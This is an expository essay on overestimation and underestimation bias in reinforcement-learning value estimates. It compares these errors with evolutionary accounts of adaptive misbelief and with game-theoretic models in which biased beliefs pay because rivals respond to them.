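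A neural-network version did as well as or better than its rivals on seven small video games, with 20 runs each. The researchers tried values of N from 2 to 9 and reported the best one for each game, so the results show how well the method can do with a well-chosen N, but not how to choose it. On two of the games, larger values of N slowed early learning but improved the final score. The paper also finds that whether overestimation or underestimation helps more depends on the task.

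### Random subsets and truncated distributions

The number of estimators adjusts pessimism only coarsely, because it must be a whole number and each extra critic requires more computation. Two widely used methods for continuous control set the amount of pessimism in other ways.

Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ), which Xinyue Chen, Che Wang, Zijian Zhou and Keith Ross introduced in 2021, lets an agent keep many critics without always using the most pessimistic one. For each update, the agent draws a few critics at random and uses the lowest of their estimates, so the strength of the correction can be set separately from the total number of critics. Suppose ten critics value an action at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Their average is 5.5 and their minimum is 1. The lowest of two randomly drawn estimates averages 3.67, and the lowest of three averages 2.75.

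Truncated quantile critics (TQC), a 2020 method by Kuznetsov and co-authors, uses critics that predict a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) uses a version with two critics. The agent draws several possible returns from each critic, discards a fixed percentage from the top, and combines the rest to form the target. If the draws are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, discarding the top 20% lowers the average from 5.5 to 4.5, and discarding the top 40% lowers it to 3.5. Adjusting this percentage gives finer control over the target than changing the number of critics.

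Truncation penalises real randomness as well as error. In the two-state task from the first section, going right pays 12 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. A perfect critic would predict five 12s and five 0s in ten draws. Discarding two of the 12s lowers the average to 36/8 = 4.5. If going left always paid 5, the agent would now wrongly prefer it, even though its critic was accurate. Taking the minimum over several perfect critics would not have this effect, because they would all estimate the average as 6.

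Debes and Tuytelaars tested whether truncation was necessary in their own agent, which learns how returns change with the action as well as how large they are. They removed truncation from this agent and the second critic from comparison agents based on TD3. They report that these corrections were crucial for stable learning and high performance on simulated robots. Because others developed these corrections, the result is some independent evidence for the earlier methods. It is weaker evidence about bias in particular, because removing a correction changes more than the average error. Removing the second critic, for example, also makes the targets noisier.

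### Current methods with adjustable pessimism

Chen and colleagues mix a pessimistic target with a more optimistic one. In their simplest version, a setting v controls the balance:

value used in the target = v × (lower of the two critics' estimates) + (1 − v) × (first critic's estimate)

In the two-action example, the clipped estimate averages −0.25 and the plain maximum averages +0.5, so their errors cancel when v is 2/3. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the clipped estimate averages 0.5 too low and the plain maximum 0.25 too high, so v must be 1/3. The correct v again depends on how far apart the actions' values are.

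The experiments also needed different values of v for different tasks. This version used 0 on Ant and Walker2d, 0.2 on HalfCheetah and 0.8 on Hopper. Two other versions combine estimates for actions from two different actors. In all three versions, lowering v moved the measured error from negative to positive, as intended, but at the chosen settings every version underestimated values on all four tasks. All three earned more reward than TD3 on every task, but these are the inventors' own results, from five runs with v tuned for each task. The agents also had a second actor, which may have helped them explore.

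Gao and colleagues instead make the penalty depend on how uncertain the critic is. Each of their two critics outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ. The agent subtracts a random multiple of σ from each mean and uses the lower result in the target. The multiplier is the absolute value of a random draw, and the variance of that draw sets the penalty's strength. At the usual variance of 0.8, the average penalty is about 0.71σ. The penalty is therefore generally larger for uncertain estimates, but the draw is sometimes near zero, so an uncertain action can occasionally look attractive.

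Gao and colleagues used the same settings on 22 tasks. On six standard tasks, their agent averaged 5,792, compared with 4,127 for SAC and 4,358 for TD3. On Walker2d, performance was stable for penalty strengths between 0.6 and 1.2, but training became unstable at 1.4. These results also come from the method's inventors. Their agent also gives less weight to uncertain experience when it trains the critics, so the improvement doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

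Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues that most methods penalise the wrong kind of uncertainty. When critics disagree, the usual reason is a lack of data, and the agent should explore such actions instead of avoiding them. Özalp's agent, STAC, has a single critic that predicts how much its own one-step target varies, because of randomness in the task and changes in the policy. The target uses

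mean − β × standard deviation

where β sets the amount of pessimism. The actor uses the same penalised value when it chooses actions.

Özalp tested five values of β on nine tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the final scores for three values on four of the tasks:

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 13,385 | 7,603 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
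| Walker2d | 4,299 | 5,842 | 5,539 |
| Landing a spacecraft in wind | 266 | 157 | −78 |

A value of β that triples the score on Hopper nearly halves it on HalfCheetah and ruins the spacecraft's landings. Özalp calls this sensitivity the method's main bottleneck, because the only way to find a good β is to try several.

On eight of the nine tasks, STAC beat a version that used the lower of two critics' estimates. This comparison with clipping is complicated because Özalp chose β and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) to give STAC its best score on each task, while the rival methods ran without dropout. Even so, DSAC, an existing method that uses the lower of two critics' estimates, did better than STAC on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. These results show that an agent can often do well without modelling uncertainty from lack of data, which is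 weaker than Özalp's claim to have proved such modelling unnecessary.

Some methods adjust the pessimism during training instead. Özalp reports that Moskovitz and co-authors (2021) treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which the agent tries different levels of pessimism and favours those that work. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) adjust the level to bring the expected bias to zero. But as with Deep Double Q-learning, the least biased agent is not always the best. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper, TD3 had the smallest average error of the six agents they measured, yet it earned less reward than all three of their more biased versions.

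## Overestimates that help learning without influencing anyone

Agents with biased value estimates sometimes earn more than agents with accurate ones. It is tempting to conclude that they have the bias because it is useful, but that runs together three different claims:

- The error benefits the agent.
- The error persists because it benefits the agent.
- The error benefits the agent through other agents' responses to it.

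An error can help by luck. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, repeat the philosopher Stephen Stich's example of Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived, but that benefit would not explain why he held the false belief. McKay and Dennett also imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast overnight to give its owner extra time in the morning. The clock has this error because the error helps, and nobody else needs to respond to it. By contrast, a fighter's overestimate of his own strength can help him by making his rivals back down.

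An overestimate is a training artifact if the learning procedure produces it whether or not it benefits the agent. It is a strategic distortion if other agents respond to it, their responses raise the agent's payoff, and it persists for that reason. An agent that is alone in its task can therefore have useful overestimates, but they can't be strategic because no other agent responds to them.

### The same bias in a good place and a bad one

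Lan and colleagues built a small task to show that overestimation can help or hurt. They adapted it from an example in Sutton and Barto's textbook in which noisy rewards make going left look attractive. Each episode starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, where the agent has eight actions that each end the episode with a reward of μ + ξ. Here μ is a fixed mean and ξ is noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. All eight actions have an expected reward of μ, so the agent should go left from A when μ is positive and right when it is negative.

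The paper is inconsistent about the size of μ. The main text gives +1 and −1, while the results caption and the appendix give +0.1 and −0.1. The experiment almost certainly used the smaller values, because the appendix also gives the true value of going left as +0.1 or −0.1, and the larger values would have made the task too easy. With a mean of +1, every reward in B would lie between 0 and 2, so going left would hardly ever look worse to the agent than going right.

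The agents stored their estimates in a table, starting from random values near 0. They used a step size of 0.01, no discounting and a replay buffer of 100 steps, and took a random action 10% of the time. With that much exploration, the best possible agent goes left in 95% of episodes when μ is positive and in 5% when it is negative. Lan and colleagues measured how far each agent was from that percentage, averaged over 5,000 runs:

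| Method | Mean reward +0.1 | Mean reward −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned the best policy fastest | Reached the best policy, but more slowly than the others |
| Maxmin Q-learning with 2, 4, 6 or 8 estimators | Moved towards the best policy | Reached it, faster with more estimators |
| Double Q-learning | Settled on a worse policy | Reached the best policy fastest |

The starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the highest of the eight in B averages about 0.14. Before the agent has received any reward from B, Q-learning's target for going left is therefore about 0.14 on average, whatever the sign of μ. This bias draws the agent to B, which is the right choice if μ is +0.1, but if μ is −0.1 the agent then has to learn to stop going there.

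Double Q-learning's failure at +0.1 is harder to explain. Lan and colleagues attribute it to underestimation, but a double estimator with independent, unbiased estimates has no bias when the actions are equally good, as all eight are here. The agent's own behaviour probably contributes, because an agent that underrates going left goes left in only 5% of episodes and so is slow to correct its mistake.

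The two versions of the task differ only in their mean reward. In both, Q-learning takes the maximum of eight noisy estimates, and the noise is the same. The bias helps in one version and hurts in the other, but the benefit isn't why the agent has the bias. When the mean reward is +0.1, overestimating is better than underestimating but no better than estimating accurately, because an agent with an accurate estimate of 0.1 for going left would go left too.

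Lan and colleagues expect overestimation to help when the noisiest parts of a task are also valuable, because it encourages exploration there. With neural networks, Maxmin started more slowly on three games but finished with better scores, and they suggest that it may have explored more early on. If so, a method that lowers value estimates increased exploration, which complicates the first explanation. They did not measure exploration in either experiment, so both explanations are still conjectures.

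### Optimism on purpose

Researchers have long made agents optimistic deliberately, to get them to explore. The method, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, is to add a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. In a simple version, the agent picks the action with the highest total of

value estimate + 1/√n

where n is the number of times it has tried the action. Suppose one action has averaged 5 over 100 tries and another has averaged 4.8 over four. Their totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the agent tries the second action. If that action keeps averaging 4.8, its total falls to 5.09 by the twelfth try, and the agent goes back to the first. It has spent eight tries on finding out that the less familiar action is probably no better.

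Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing an exploration bonus with maximization bias, which they call overoptimism "in the face of apparent certainty". The bonus is largest before the agent has tried an action, whereas maximization bias appears only after the agent has updated its estimates. In the roulette experiment, Q-learning still valued every bet at over $22 after updating each one 100,000 times. A bonus of 1/√n would have shrunk to about 0.003 by then.

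The bonus also doesn't change the stored value estimate if the agent adds it only when choosing an action. The agent can explore as if an action were worth 5.3 while its stored estimate stays at 4.8. Maximization bias does change the stored estimate, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that Thrun and Schwartz had seen that these overestimates, unlike deliberate optimism, can hinder learning the best policy.

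In Lan and colleagues' task, a bonus would also have sent the agent to B early on, even when B was the wrong place to go, because the agent starts with no information about B. But the bonus would have faded with each visit, while the overestimate from taking a maximum lasts as long as the estimates are noisy, and with a constant step size they stay noisy.

### By-products and design features

McKay and Dennett, who call any false belief a misbelief, similarly ask whether humans have evolved to hold some misbeliefs because they were useful. Some misbeliefs, such as delusions after a brain injury, come from a breakdown in the belief-forming system. Others arise when the system works normally. Most of these are by-products that evolution has tolerated, like the rounding error of a pocket calculator that gives 9.999999 for 10 ÷ 3 × 3. McKay and Dennett are looking for any that are design features.

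They set three strict conditions. The misbelief must have been useful systematically, not just in a freak case like Harry's. It must be a real belief rather than a cautious way of acting. It must also be useful in itself, not just the output of a system that is useful overall. They illustrate the last condition with a smoke detector. A detector that gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but each false alarm is still a nuisance, and a detector that made neither mistake would be better than both.

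McKay and Dennett accept only one of the candidates they consider: positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or one's family. One of their examples is a late-1980s study of gay men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low. The difference remained after controlling for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and self-reported health. One proposed explanation is that hopeful beliefs reduce the body's stress response. If that is right, the false belief benefits the believer without any help from other people. But the finding is a correlation, and the men who accepted death may have been sicker in ways the controls missed.

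Other researchers disagreed about how common adaptive misbeliefs are. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, argues that few if any of the false beliefs people get from one another are adaptations, and that these beliefs tend to result from limitations of the mechanisms that produce them. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think adaptive belief systems rely heavily on misbeliefs, but find the case for positive illusions weak. Millikan (2010) also doubts that positive illusions are adaptive misbeliefs. McKay and Dennett reply in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* that some critics are too attached to the presumption that false beliefs are harmful.

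By these standards, maximization bias in ordinary Q-learning is a by-product of an update rule that is working as written. McKay and Dennett argue that a false signal can have a lasting effect only if whatever receives it does not learn to discount it, and the bias meets this condition. People who wear distorting lenses adjust within days, but a Q-learning agent never compares its past estimates with the returns that followed, so it keeps using the maximum without correcting for the bias.

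### When one mistake costs more than another

The best-developed argument for useful bias is error management theory, which Haselton and Nettle set out mathematically in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). They argue that if one of two kinds of mistake has been more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful one.

The main example is an animal that sees a long, thin object in the grass, which may be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common. Moving away from a stick wastes a little energy, a loss of 1, while staying near a snake can bring a loss of up to 50. Let p be the probability of a snake given what the animal can see. Using the maximum loss of 50, the expected loss is 50p for staying and 1 − p for moving away, so the animal should move away whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it should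 move only when p is above 50%.

Haselton and Nettle write that an animal at this threshold accepts that there is a snake when a stick is over five times more likely. But that figure measures how much better the evidence fits a stick than a snake. Sticks are also nine times as common as snakes, so a stick is really about 50 times more likely.

It is less clear that the animal needs a false belief. Haselton and Nettle count an animal as believing something if it behaves or reasons as though it were true, so by their definition an animal that moves away believes there is a snake. McKay and Dennett object that a cautious rule for action would work just as well. People who look before crossing an empty road only have to believe that a car might be coming, not that one is.

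This objection is more precise for a reinforcement-learning agent, because its value estimates are separate from its rule for choosing actions. Suppose the chance of a snake is 5%. The true action values are then −2.5 for staying and −0.95 for moving away, so an agent with accurate estimates moves away even though the object is almost certainly a stick. The action values already account for one mistake being worse than the other, so that difference is no reason to make the estimates too high or too low.

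Error management could still favour biased estimates in an agent that can't act cautiously in any other way. A Q-learning agent with no exploration bonus explores only through its value estimates and a fixed rate of random actions, so raising the estimates may be the easiest way to get it to try things. McKay and Dennett allow for a similar possibility in evolution, where the simplest solution may not be available.

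Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be biased*, criticises attempts to extend error management to optimism in general. She agrees that the theory has done well with narrow cases such as snakes, where seeing one reliably triggers a particular response. But someone who thinks they are unlikely to be mugged might be avoiding dangerous streets or might be taking no precautions. We can't tell whether their optimism leads to the less harmful mistake without knowing what they will do.

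Optimism can also lead to harmful mistakes. An overconfident entrepreneur may keep investing in a failing business and lose more money when it fails. Jefferson also cites a study of a flu outbreak at a college, in which unrealistically optimistic people reported weaker intentions to take precautions such as washing their hands. She acknowledges that bad results in one area do not show that optimism is harmful overall.

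Her objection about the link to action is weaker for a Q-learning agent, because each estimate is for a particular action, and raising it makes the agent more likely to take that action. Another of her objections applies fully. If optimism were a form of error management, it should vary with the potential gains and losses from acting. Jefferson finds that in people it varies with other things, such as whether they expect to have to justify their predictions. Maximization bias also doesn't grow with the reward lost by a wrong choice. When the best action is clearly better than the rest, a mistake loses more reward, but the bias is smaller.

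### A designer who tunes the bias

The bias can be a by-product that sometimes helps, but a designer can also adjust it. Lan and colleagues picked the best-scoring number of estimators for each of their seven games, so they were in effect choosing a level of bias by its score. That level is kept because it helps the agent score well, even though the agent plays alone and has no other player to influence.

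In their small task, a designer who wanted Maxmin to learn as fast as possible would use one estimator (ordinary Q-learning) when the mean reward in B was +0.1, and many when it was −0.1. The update rule produces its error in each run whether or not the error helps, but across runs the designer keeps the rule whose errors help most. Natural selection would work in much the same way on the systems that produce beliefs.

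But the designer may be selecting for something other than the bias, because the number of estimators also changes how much the estimates vary and which actions the agent tries. McKay and Dennett discuss a similar case, the car mirror that makes objects look further away than they are. Its makers curve the mirror to widen the field of view and accept the distortion as a by-product. Five estimators might likewise score well because their estimates are steadier, with the lower values as a side effect.

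An experimenter could test whether the bias itself helps learning by subtracting a fixed amount from the next state's value in every target. This would shift the estimates without directly changing how noisy they are. If the best amount to subtract were not zero, and stayed the same in fresh runs, that would be better evidence that the bias itself helps.

Fresh runs are necessary because the winning setting may have scored well partly by luck. For each game, Lan and colleagues chose among 40 settings, which combined eight options for the number of estimators with five step sizes. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the noise but does not remove it.

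The tuned bias is still a training artifact, even though the designer is another agent and keeps the bias for its benefits. She responds to the game score, which the agent's value estimates affect only through the agent's own actions. The bias would earn the same reward if she never looked at it. Her role would be different if she read the value estimates and gave more computing time or easier tasks to agents that expected high returns. An inflated estimate could then benefit the agent through her response, even if it made the agent no better at the game.

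## False beliefs that pay because other agents respond to them

A false belief can benefit its holder even when it makes the holder's own choices worse, if other agents respond in ways that more than make up for the loss. Suppose a seller would take 80 for her house, and a buyer who would pay up to 110 can make her one final offer. If he knows that she will take 80, he offers 80. But if she wrongly believes that somebody else will pay 100, she will turn down anything less, so a buyer who knows what she believes offers 100. Her error earns her 20. If he doesn't know about her belief, he offers 80, she refuses, and the error earns her nothing. Merely claiming to have another buyer would be less effective, because he could still offer 80 and she would have good reason to accept.

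Economists call this kind of advantage commitment. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, trace the idea back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1960 discussion of the commitment value of decision rules. An agent bound to a rule can do better than one free to choose the best action each time, because others adjust to the rule.

Spelled out in full, the definition of a strategic distortion has four conditions:

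1. The error changes its holder's behaviour, which includes any estimate the holder reports or displays.
2. Other agents detect the error, or learn to expect the behaviour it causes.
3. Their response gives the holder a higher payoff than an accurate estimate would earn against the same agents.
4. Some process, such as learning, imitation or natural selection, keeps the error because it pays.

The house seller meets the first three. She would meet the fourth only if, for example, other sellers copied her attitude because she got a good price.

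### Two firms in one market

Heifetz and Spiegel (1999), in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, built a model in which all four conditions hold. Two players each choose an action, and a player who chooses x against a rival's y earns

payoff = (a − by − x) · x

The number a sets how much the player's own action returns, and b sets how much the rival's action reduces that return. With a = 10 and b = 1, the players could be two firms selling the same product at no cost. Each chooses its output, and the price is 10 minus their total output. (The model requires b to lie strictly between −1 and 1, but Heifetz and Spiegel also use b = 1 as a limiting case.)

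A realist knows the true value of a. An optimist believes that it is a + k, and so overestimates the return to his own output. Given a rival's output of y, he produces (a + k − by)/2, which would maximise his payoff if he were right. The model assumes that the two firms settle on a pair of outputs at which each firm, by its own estimate, is doing the best it can against the other. The results for a = 10 and b = 1 are:

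| Firm | Rival | Firm's output | Rival's output | Firm's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Realist | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| Optimist, k = 2.5 | Realist who responds | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Optimist, k = 2.5 | Realist who keeps producing 3.33 | 4.58 | 3.33 | 9.55 | 6.94 |
| Realist | Optimist, k = 2 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 12.44 |
| Optimist, k = 2 | Optimist, k = 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

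The optimist with k = 2.5 produces too much. Against a rival who ignores this, he earns 9.55, which is 1.56 less than a realist would. But a rival who responds cuts her output to 2.5, which keeps the price up, so he produces 5 and earns 12.5. A firm that could publicly fix its output before its rival chose would produce and earn the same amounts, so the false belief gives him the full advantage of moving first.

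He would also look like an overestimating agent in the experiments described earlier. He expects to earn (12.5 − 2.5 − 5) × 5 = 25 and gets 12.5, so his value estimate is twice his return. Someone who saw only the size and sign of that gap could not tell that the error increases his earnings.

Heifetz and colleagues explain why a small bias nearly always raises a player's payoff when others respond to it. A realist is at the peak of her payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a slight change in her output barely lowers her payoff. The effect of her rival's response need not be small. With k = 0.1, the optimist loses 0.0025 against a rival who doesn't respond, but gains about 0.11 against one who does.

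### The bias that survives selection

The best size for the bias follows from the one thing that a realist leaves out. When a firm raises its output by one small unit, a responsive rival cuts hers by b/2 units, and each unit she cuts is worth bx to the firm. Her response therefore adds b²x/2 to the return on each extra unit. A realist ignores this because she treats her rival's output as given. An optimist ignores it too, but he adds k to the return on each unit by mistake. His mistake exactly makes up for the omission when

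k = b²x/2

With b = 1 and an output of 5, this gives the 2.5 used above.

If both firms have the same bias, each produces x = (a + k)/(2 + b). Substituting this for x gives k = b²(a + k)/(4 + 2b), and solving for k gives the bias at which neither firm would do better with a different one:

k = b²a / (4 + 2b − b²)

With a = 10 and b = 1, the stable bias is 2. When b = 0, neither firm affects the other and the stable bias is zero.

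Heifetz and Spiegel show that a population reaches this bias from almost any starting mix. With b = 1, the best bias against a rival whose bias is j is (10 − j)/4. The model does not allow biases below −10, so the best bias is never above 5. Once firms with biases above 5 have died out, the best bias is never below 1.25, and once those below 1.25 have died out too, it is never above 2.19. The range keeps narrowing until only 2 is left. This requires biases that earn more to spread faster, whether because successful people have more children, pass their outlook on to their children, or attract imitators.

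The process selects for individual payoff, which can leave everyone worse off. Two optimists earn 8 each, whereas two realists would earn 11.11. Neither optimist gains by becoming realistic alone, because a realist earns only 7.11 against an optimist with k = 2. The third condition therefore compares the holder's payoff with what an accurate estimate would earn against the same agents. When b = −0.5, each player's action helps the other, and the stable bias of 0.91 benefits both. Two players with that bias earn 46.3 each, compared with 44.4 each for two realists.

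Heifetz and Spiegel explain that an optimist can see his own profits and stay optimistic because he discounts the evidence against his belief. Suppose a is 15 in half of all periods and 5 in the other half, so its true average is 10. If he dismisses two of every three bad periods as flukes, he counts three good periods for each bad one and estimates an average of 12.5. More data does not correct the error. Someone who counts every period learns the true average but earns less, so selection favours both the optimistic belief and the faulty way of learning that produces it.

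### When pessimism pays

With other payoffs, a player can do better by underestimating the return to his own actions. In Heifetz and Spiegel's general model, the direction of the bias depends on whether a rival's action helps or hurts the player, and on whether the rival responds to a larger action by doing more or by doing less:

| | Rival responds by doing less | Rival responds by doing more |
|---|---|---|
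| Rival's action hurts the player | Optimism (firms choosing how much to produce) | Pessimism (an arms race) |
| Rival's action helps the player | Pessimism (paying for a public good) | Optimism (firms setting prices for similar products) |

A country that underrates its own weapons buys fewer, and its rival then buys fewer too. Someone who thinks her donations achieve little gives less, and others make up part of the difference. The main text of the 2001 version of the paper lists both examples among the games that favour optimism, but a footnote correctly derives signs that put them among those that favour pessimism.

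The model leaves open whether the player needs a false belief. The optimist acts as though each unit of output brought him an extra k. A firm owner who knows the true value of a but enjoys producing would act the same way and get the same response. Heifetz and colleagues treat both cases as "dispositions", meaning any gap between what players try to maximise and what they actually earn. In the same market game with b = 0.2, they find that selection among more and less spiteful players would settle on those who count each unit of a rival's payoff as a loss of about 0.09. The model therefore gives a reason for committed behaviour, and a false belief is only one way to produce it. McKay and Dennett require an adaptive misbelief to be a real belief, not just a way of acting, and separate evidence is needed to show that it is.

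### False beliefs about the other player

The optimist in the market game is wrong about the return to his own output. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies players who are wrong about the other player's strategy. Each player has a rule that turns the rival's actual strategy into a perceived one, and plays the best response to the perceived strategy. In equilibrium, neither player could earn more with a different rule, given the other's rule.

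One of their examples is the same market scaled up to a = 10. A firm that believes its rival will produce nothing produces 5. If the rival has accurate beliefs and responds, it produces 2.5, and the deluded firm earns 12.5, as the optimist does. Two firms with accurate, responsive beliefs are therefore not in equilibrium, because either could gain by becoming deluded.

The two realists' outputs of 3.33 can still be stable if both firms have what Heller and Winter call blind beliefs. Each firm is convinced that the other will produce 3.33 and ignores any evidence that it won't. These beliefs are correct, and neither firm can gain from a bias because its rival would not respond to it.

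Heifetz and Spiegel's model assumes that all players respond to their rivals, though they differ in how much they overrate their own returns. Against the optimist with k = 2.5, a realist who responds earns 6.25, while a realist known to produce 3.33 whatever happens earns 6.94. If selection could also act on responsiveness, it might favour players who refuse to adjust, and the optimist would then lose its advantage. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium in which one player is stubborn and gains by it while the other has accurate beliefs and adapts, so we can't tell from theory alone which player will adapt to the other.

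Their second example has two shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers buy where the price plus the cost of the trip is lower. If travelling the whole street costs 1, shops with accurate beliefs charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. Suppose each shop believes the other charges 3 when it really charges 2. The best response to 3 is 2, so both charge 2 and earn 1 each.

Heller and Winter's rule keeps prices at 2 because the false belief makes each shop match the other's price cuts without intending to, which makes cutting unprofitable. If a shop overrated the other's price but always charged 2, the other could cut its price to 1.5 and earn 1.125. Under the rule, a shop that sees a price of 1.5 believes it to be 2 and responds with 1.5, so the shop that made the cut earns only 0.75.

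Heller and Winter call a player's belief about an opponent's strategy wishful thinking when the believed strategy would be better for the player than the real one. They find wishful thinking in games where both players do more when the other does more, and in games where both do less. They find pessimism when the players respond in opposite ways, as in some contests between a favourite and an underdog. For public goods, where everyone gives less when others give more, their model predicts the same behaviour as Heifetz and Spiegel's, although Heifetz and Spiegel predict pessimism there. A person gives less if she underrates what her own donation achieves, as in Heifetz and Spiegel's model, or if she overrates what others will give, as in Heller and Winter's.

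### Biases that need data to pay

A fixed bias suits only some circumstances. In the market game, a firm that always overestimates a by 2.5 does well against a realist when a is 10. When a is only 4, the firm earns 1.5, while a realist in its place would earn 1.78. The best bias in that case is 1, which earns 2. A firm whose error rose and fell with a would do better than both a realist and a firm with a fixed error.

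*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies errors that adapt in this way. Its agents hold a theory with some parameters left open. They estimate these parameters by correctly applying Bayes' rule to their own experience, but the theory excludes the truth, so the estimates are wrong. The theory spreads if the agents who hold it earn more than others.

In the main example, pairs of firms choose how much to produce after each receives a private signal about demand. Some newcomers believe that the two firms' signals are more alike than they are. They therefore misjudge how much their rivals are producing, and so draw the wrong conclusion from market prices about how strongly output affects price. When firms are matched at random, these newcomers earn more than firms with correct beliefs. If they already know how strongly output affects price, however, the same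 misperception makes them earn less. The direct effect of the misperception lowers their profits, and they gain only because their wrong conclusion about prices changes their behaviour in the opposite direction by a larger amount.

He and Libgober prove that a population with correct beliefs can be safe from every rival group with a fixed false belief and still lose out to a group that learns through a false theory. They construct agents who think that results depend only on their own actions, not on their opponent's. In each situation, these agents learn from the data to choose the action they would have committed to in advance if they could. He and Libgober designed the theory for the proof, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary learners would arrive at anything similar.

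The result also shows that an estimate can be a strategic distortion even if it keeps changing in response to evidence. In this model, such estimates can be the only errors that benefit the agent that holds them.

Theories that lead to restraint also do better when agents mostly meet others who share their theory. In the market game with b = 1, two firms with the same bias earn the most, 12.5 each, when both underestimate a by 2.5 and so produce only 2.5 each. They do well because they share the error, not because either firm responds to the other's error, so this would not be a strategic distortion. They would do equally well if neither could observe the other's beliefs.

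### Where accurate beliefs win

He and Libgober note that in problems with only one agent, correct beliefs do at least as well as false ones in the long run, except when the data can't distinguish between possibilities. This fits Heifetz and Spiegel's model, in which b = 0 gives zero bias. False beliefs can also bring no advantage when other agents are present. In a market with very many traders, no individual noticeably affects the price, so nobody has a reason to respond to one trader's bias. Heifetz and Spiegel cite Sandroni (2000), who shows that accurate traders drive inaccurate ones out of such markets.

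Heller and Winter add two more cases. The first is a game in which one action is best whatever the other player does, such as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. A player's false belief about the other cannot change his own action, so it fails the first condition. The second is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player doing worse than in the ordinary equilibrium could switch to accurate beliefs and secure at least the equilibrium payoff. Both players can do this and their payoffs have a fixed total, so neither can do better than the equilibrium payoff. False beliefs therefore bring no strategic gain in any two-player contest with a fixed prize and no cost of competing, at least against opponents who are free to hold accurate beliefs.

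### Overconfidence that nobody responds to

Johnson and Fowler's 2011 model of the evolution of overconfidence is a harder case. Two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one does, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger, but it can't judge its rival's strength precisely. Overconfidence spreads if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from a fight.

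Suppose the resource is worth 10, each side loses 2 if they fight, and the stronger side always wins. If the weaker side claims the resource, it gains 10 when its rival stays out and loses 2 when its rival fights. Claiming therefore brings an average gain if the chance that the rival stays out is more than one in six. Under the model's decision rule, an individual that knows it is weaker never claims the resource, so it misses every such opportunity, while an overconfident one takes them.

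The benefit requires the rival to stay out, but not to notice the overconfidence. A rival who overrates the weaker individual's strength would have stayed out anyway, so the second condition fails. The case is closer to error management, discussed in the previous section, because the bias compensates for a decision rule that ignores how much less harm a failed claim does than a missed prize. An individual with accurate beliefs who compared the expected payoffs would make the same claims.

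This would become a strategic distortion if overconfident individuals carried themselves differently and rivals who noticed were more likely to back down. The error would then benefit overconfident individuals because of how their rivals responded. An observer who saw only that overconfident individuals won more resources could not tell the two cases apart.

### Does anyone have to see the bias?

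Heifetz and Spiegel also ask what happens if players can't always recognise each other's bias. Let p be the share of meetings in which neither player can. In those meetings, both know the average bias in the population and respond to that. The stable bias becomes

k = 2(1 − p)b²a / (8 + 4b − 2b² − pb³)

For a = 10 and b = 1, this gives:

| Share of meetings in which players see each other's bias | Stable bias |
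|---|---|
| All | 2.00 |
| Half | 1.05 |
| One in ten | 0.22 |
| None | 0 |

To sustain the bias, other players must respond to the individual player's own bias. A response to the population's average is not enough, because one player's belief has almost no effect on that average. Heifetz and Spiegel also analyse a case in which players sometimes face a task with no other player in it. An error made alone lowers a player's payoff as much as an error no one can see, so the formula for the stable bias is the same, with p now standing for the share of such tasks.

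According to Heifetz and Spiegel, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when players never observe each other's types, evolution leads them to behave as if they were maximising their true payoffs. This agrees with the last row of the table, and it conflicts with the earlier results only if one assumption about visibility is treated as the normal case. Whether a strategic bias can persist in a particular setting depends on how often others can see it and how much they change their behaviour when they do. Heller and Winter likewise find that all their results hold if players recognise a biased opponent with a probability close to one, but only some hold at low probabilities.

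The groups differ more deeply over the case where everyone can see everything. According to Heifetz and colleagues, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya find that a population can then be stable only if its outcome is efficient. The outcome in which two optimists earn 8 each is inefficient, because they could earn 12.5 each if each produced 2.5. The results probably differ because Heifetz and Spiegel's players can vary only in how much they overrate their own returns, whereas a wider range of types would include some that cooperate with their own kind and play aggressively against everyone else. The bias of 2 is therefore predicted to be stable only within one family of errors, and it might not survive competition from other kinds of players.

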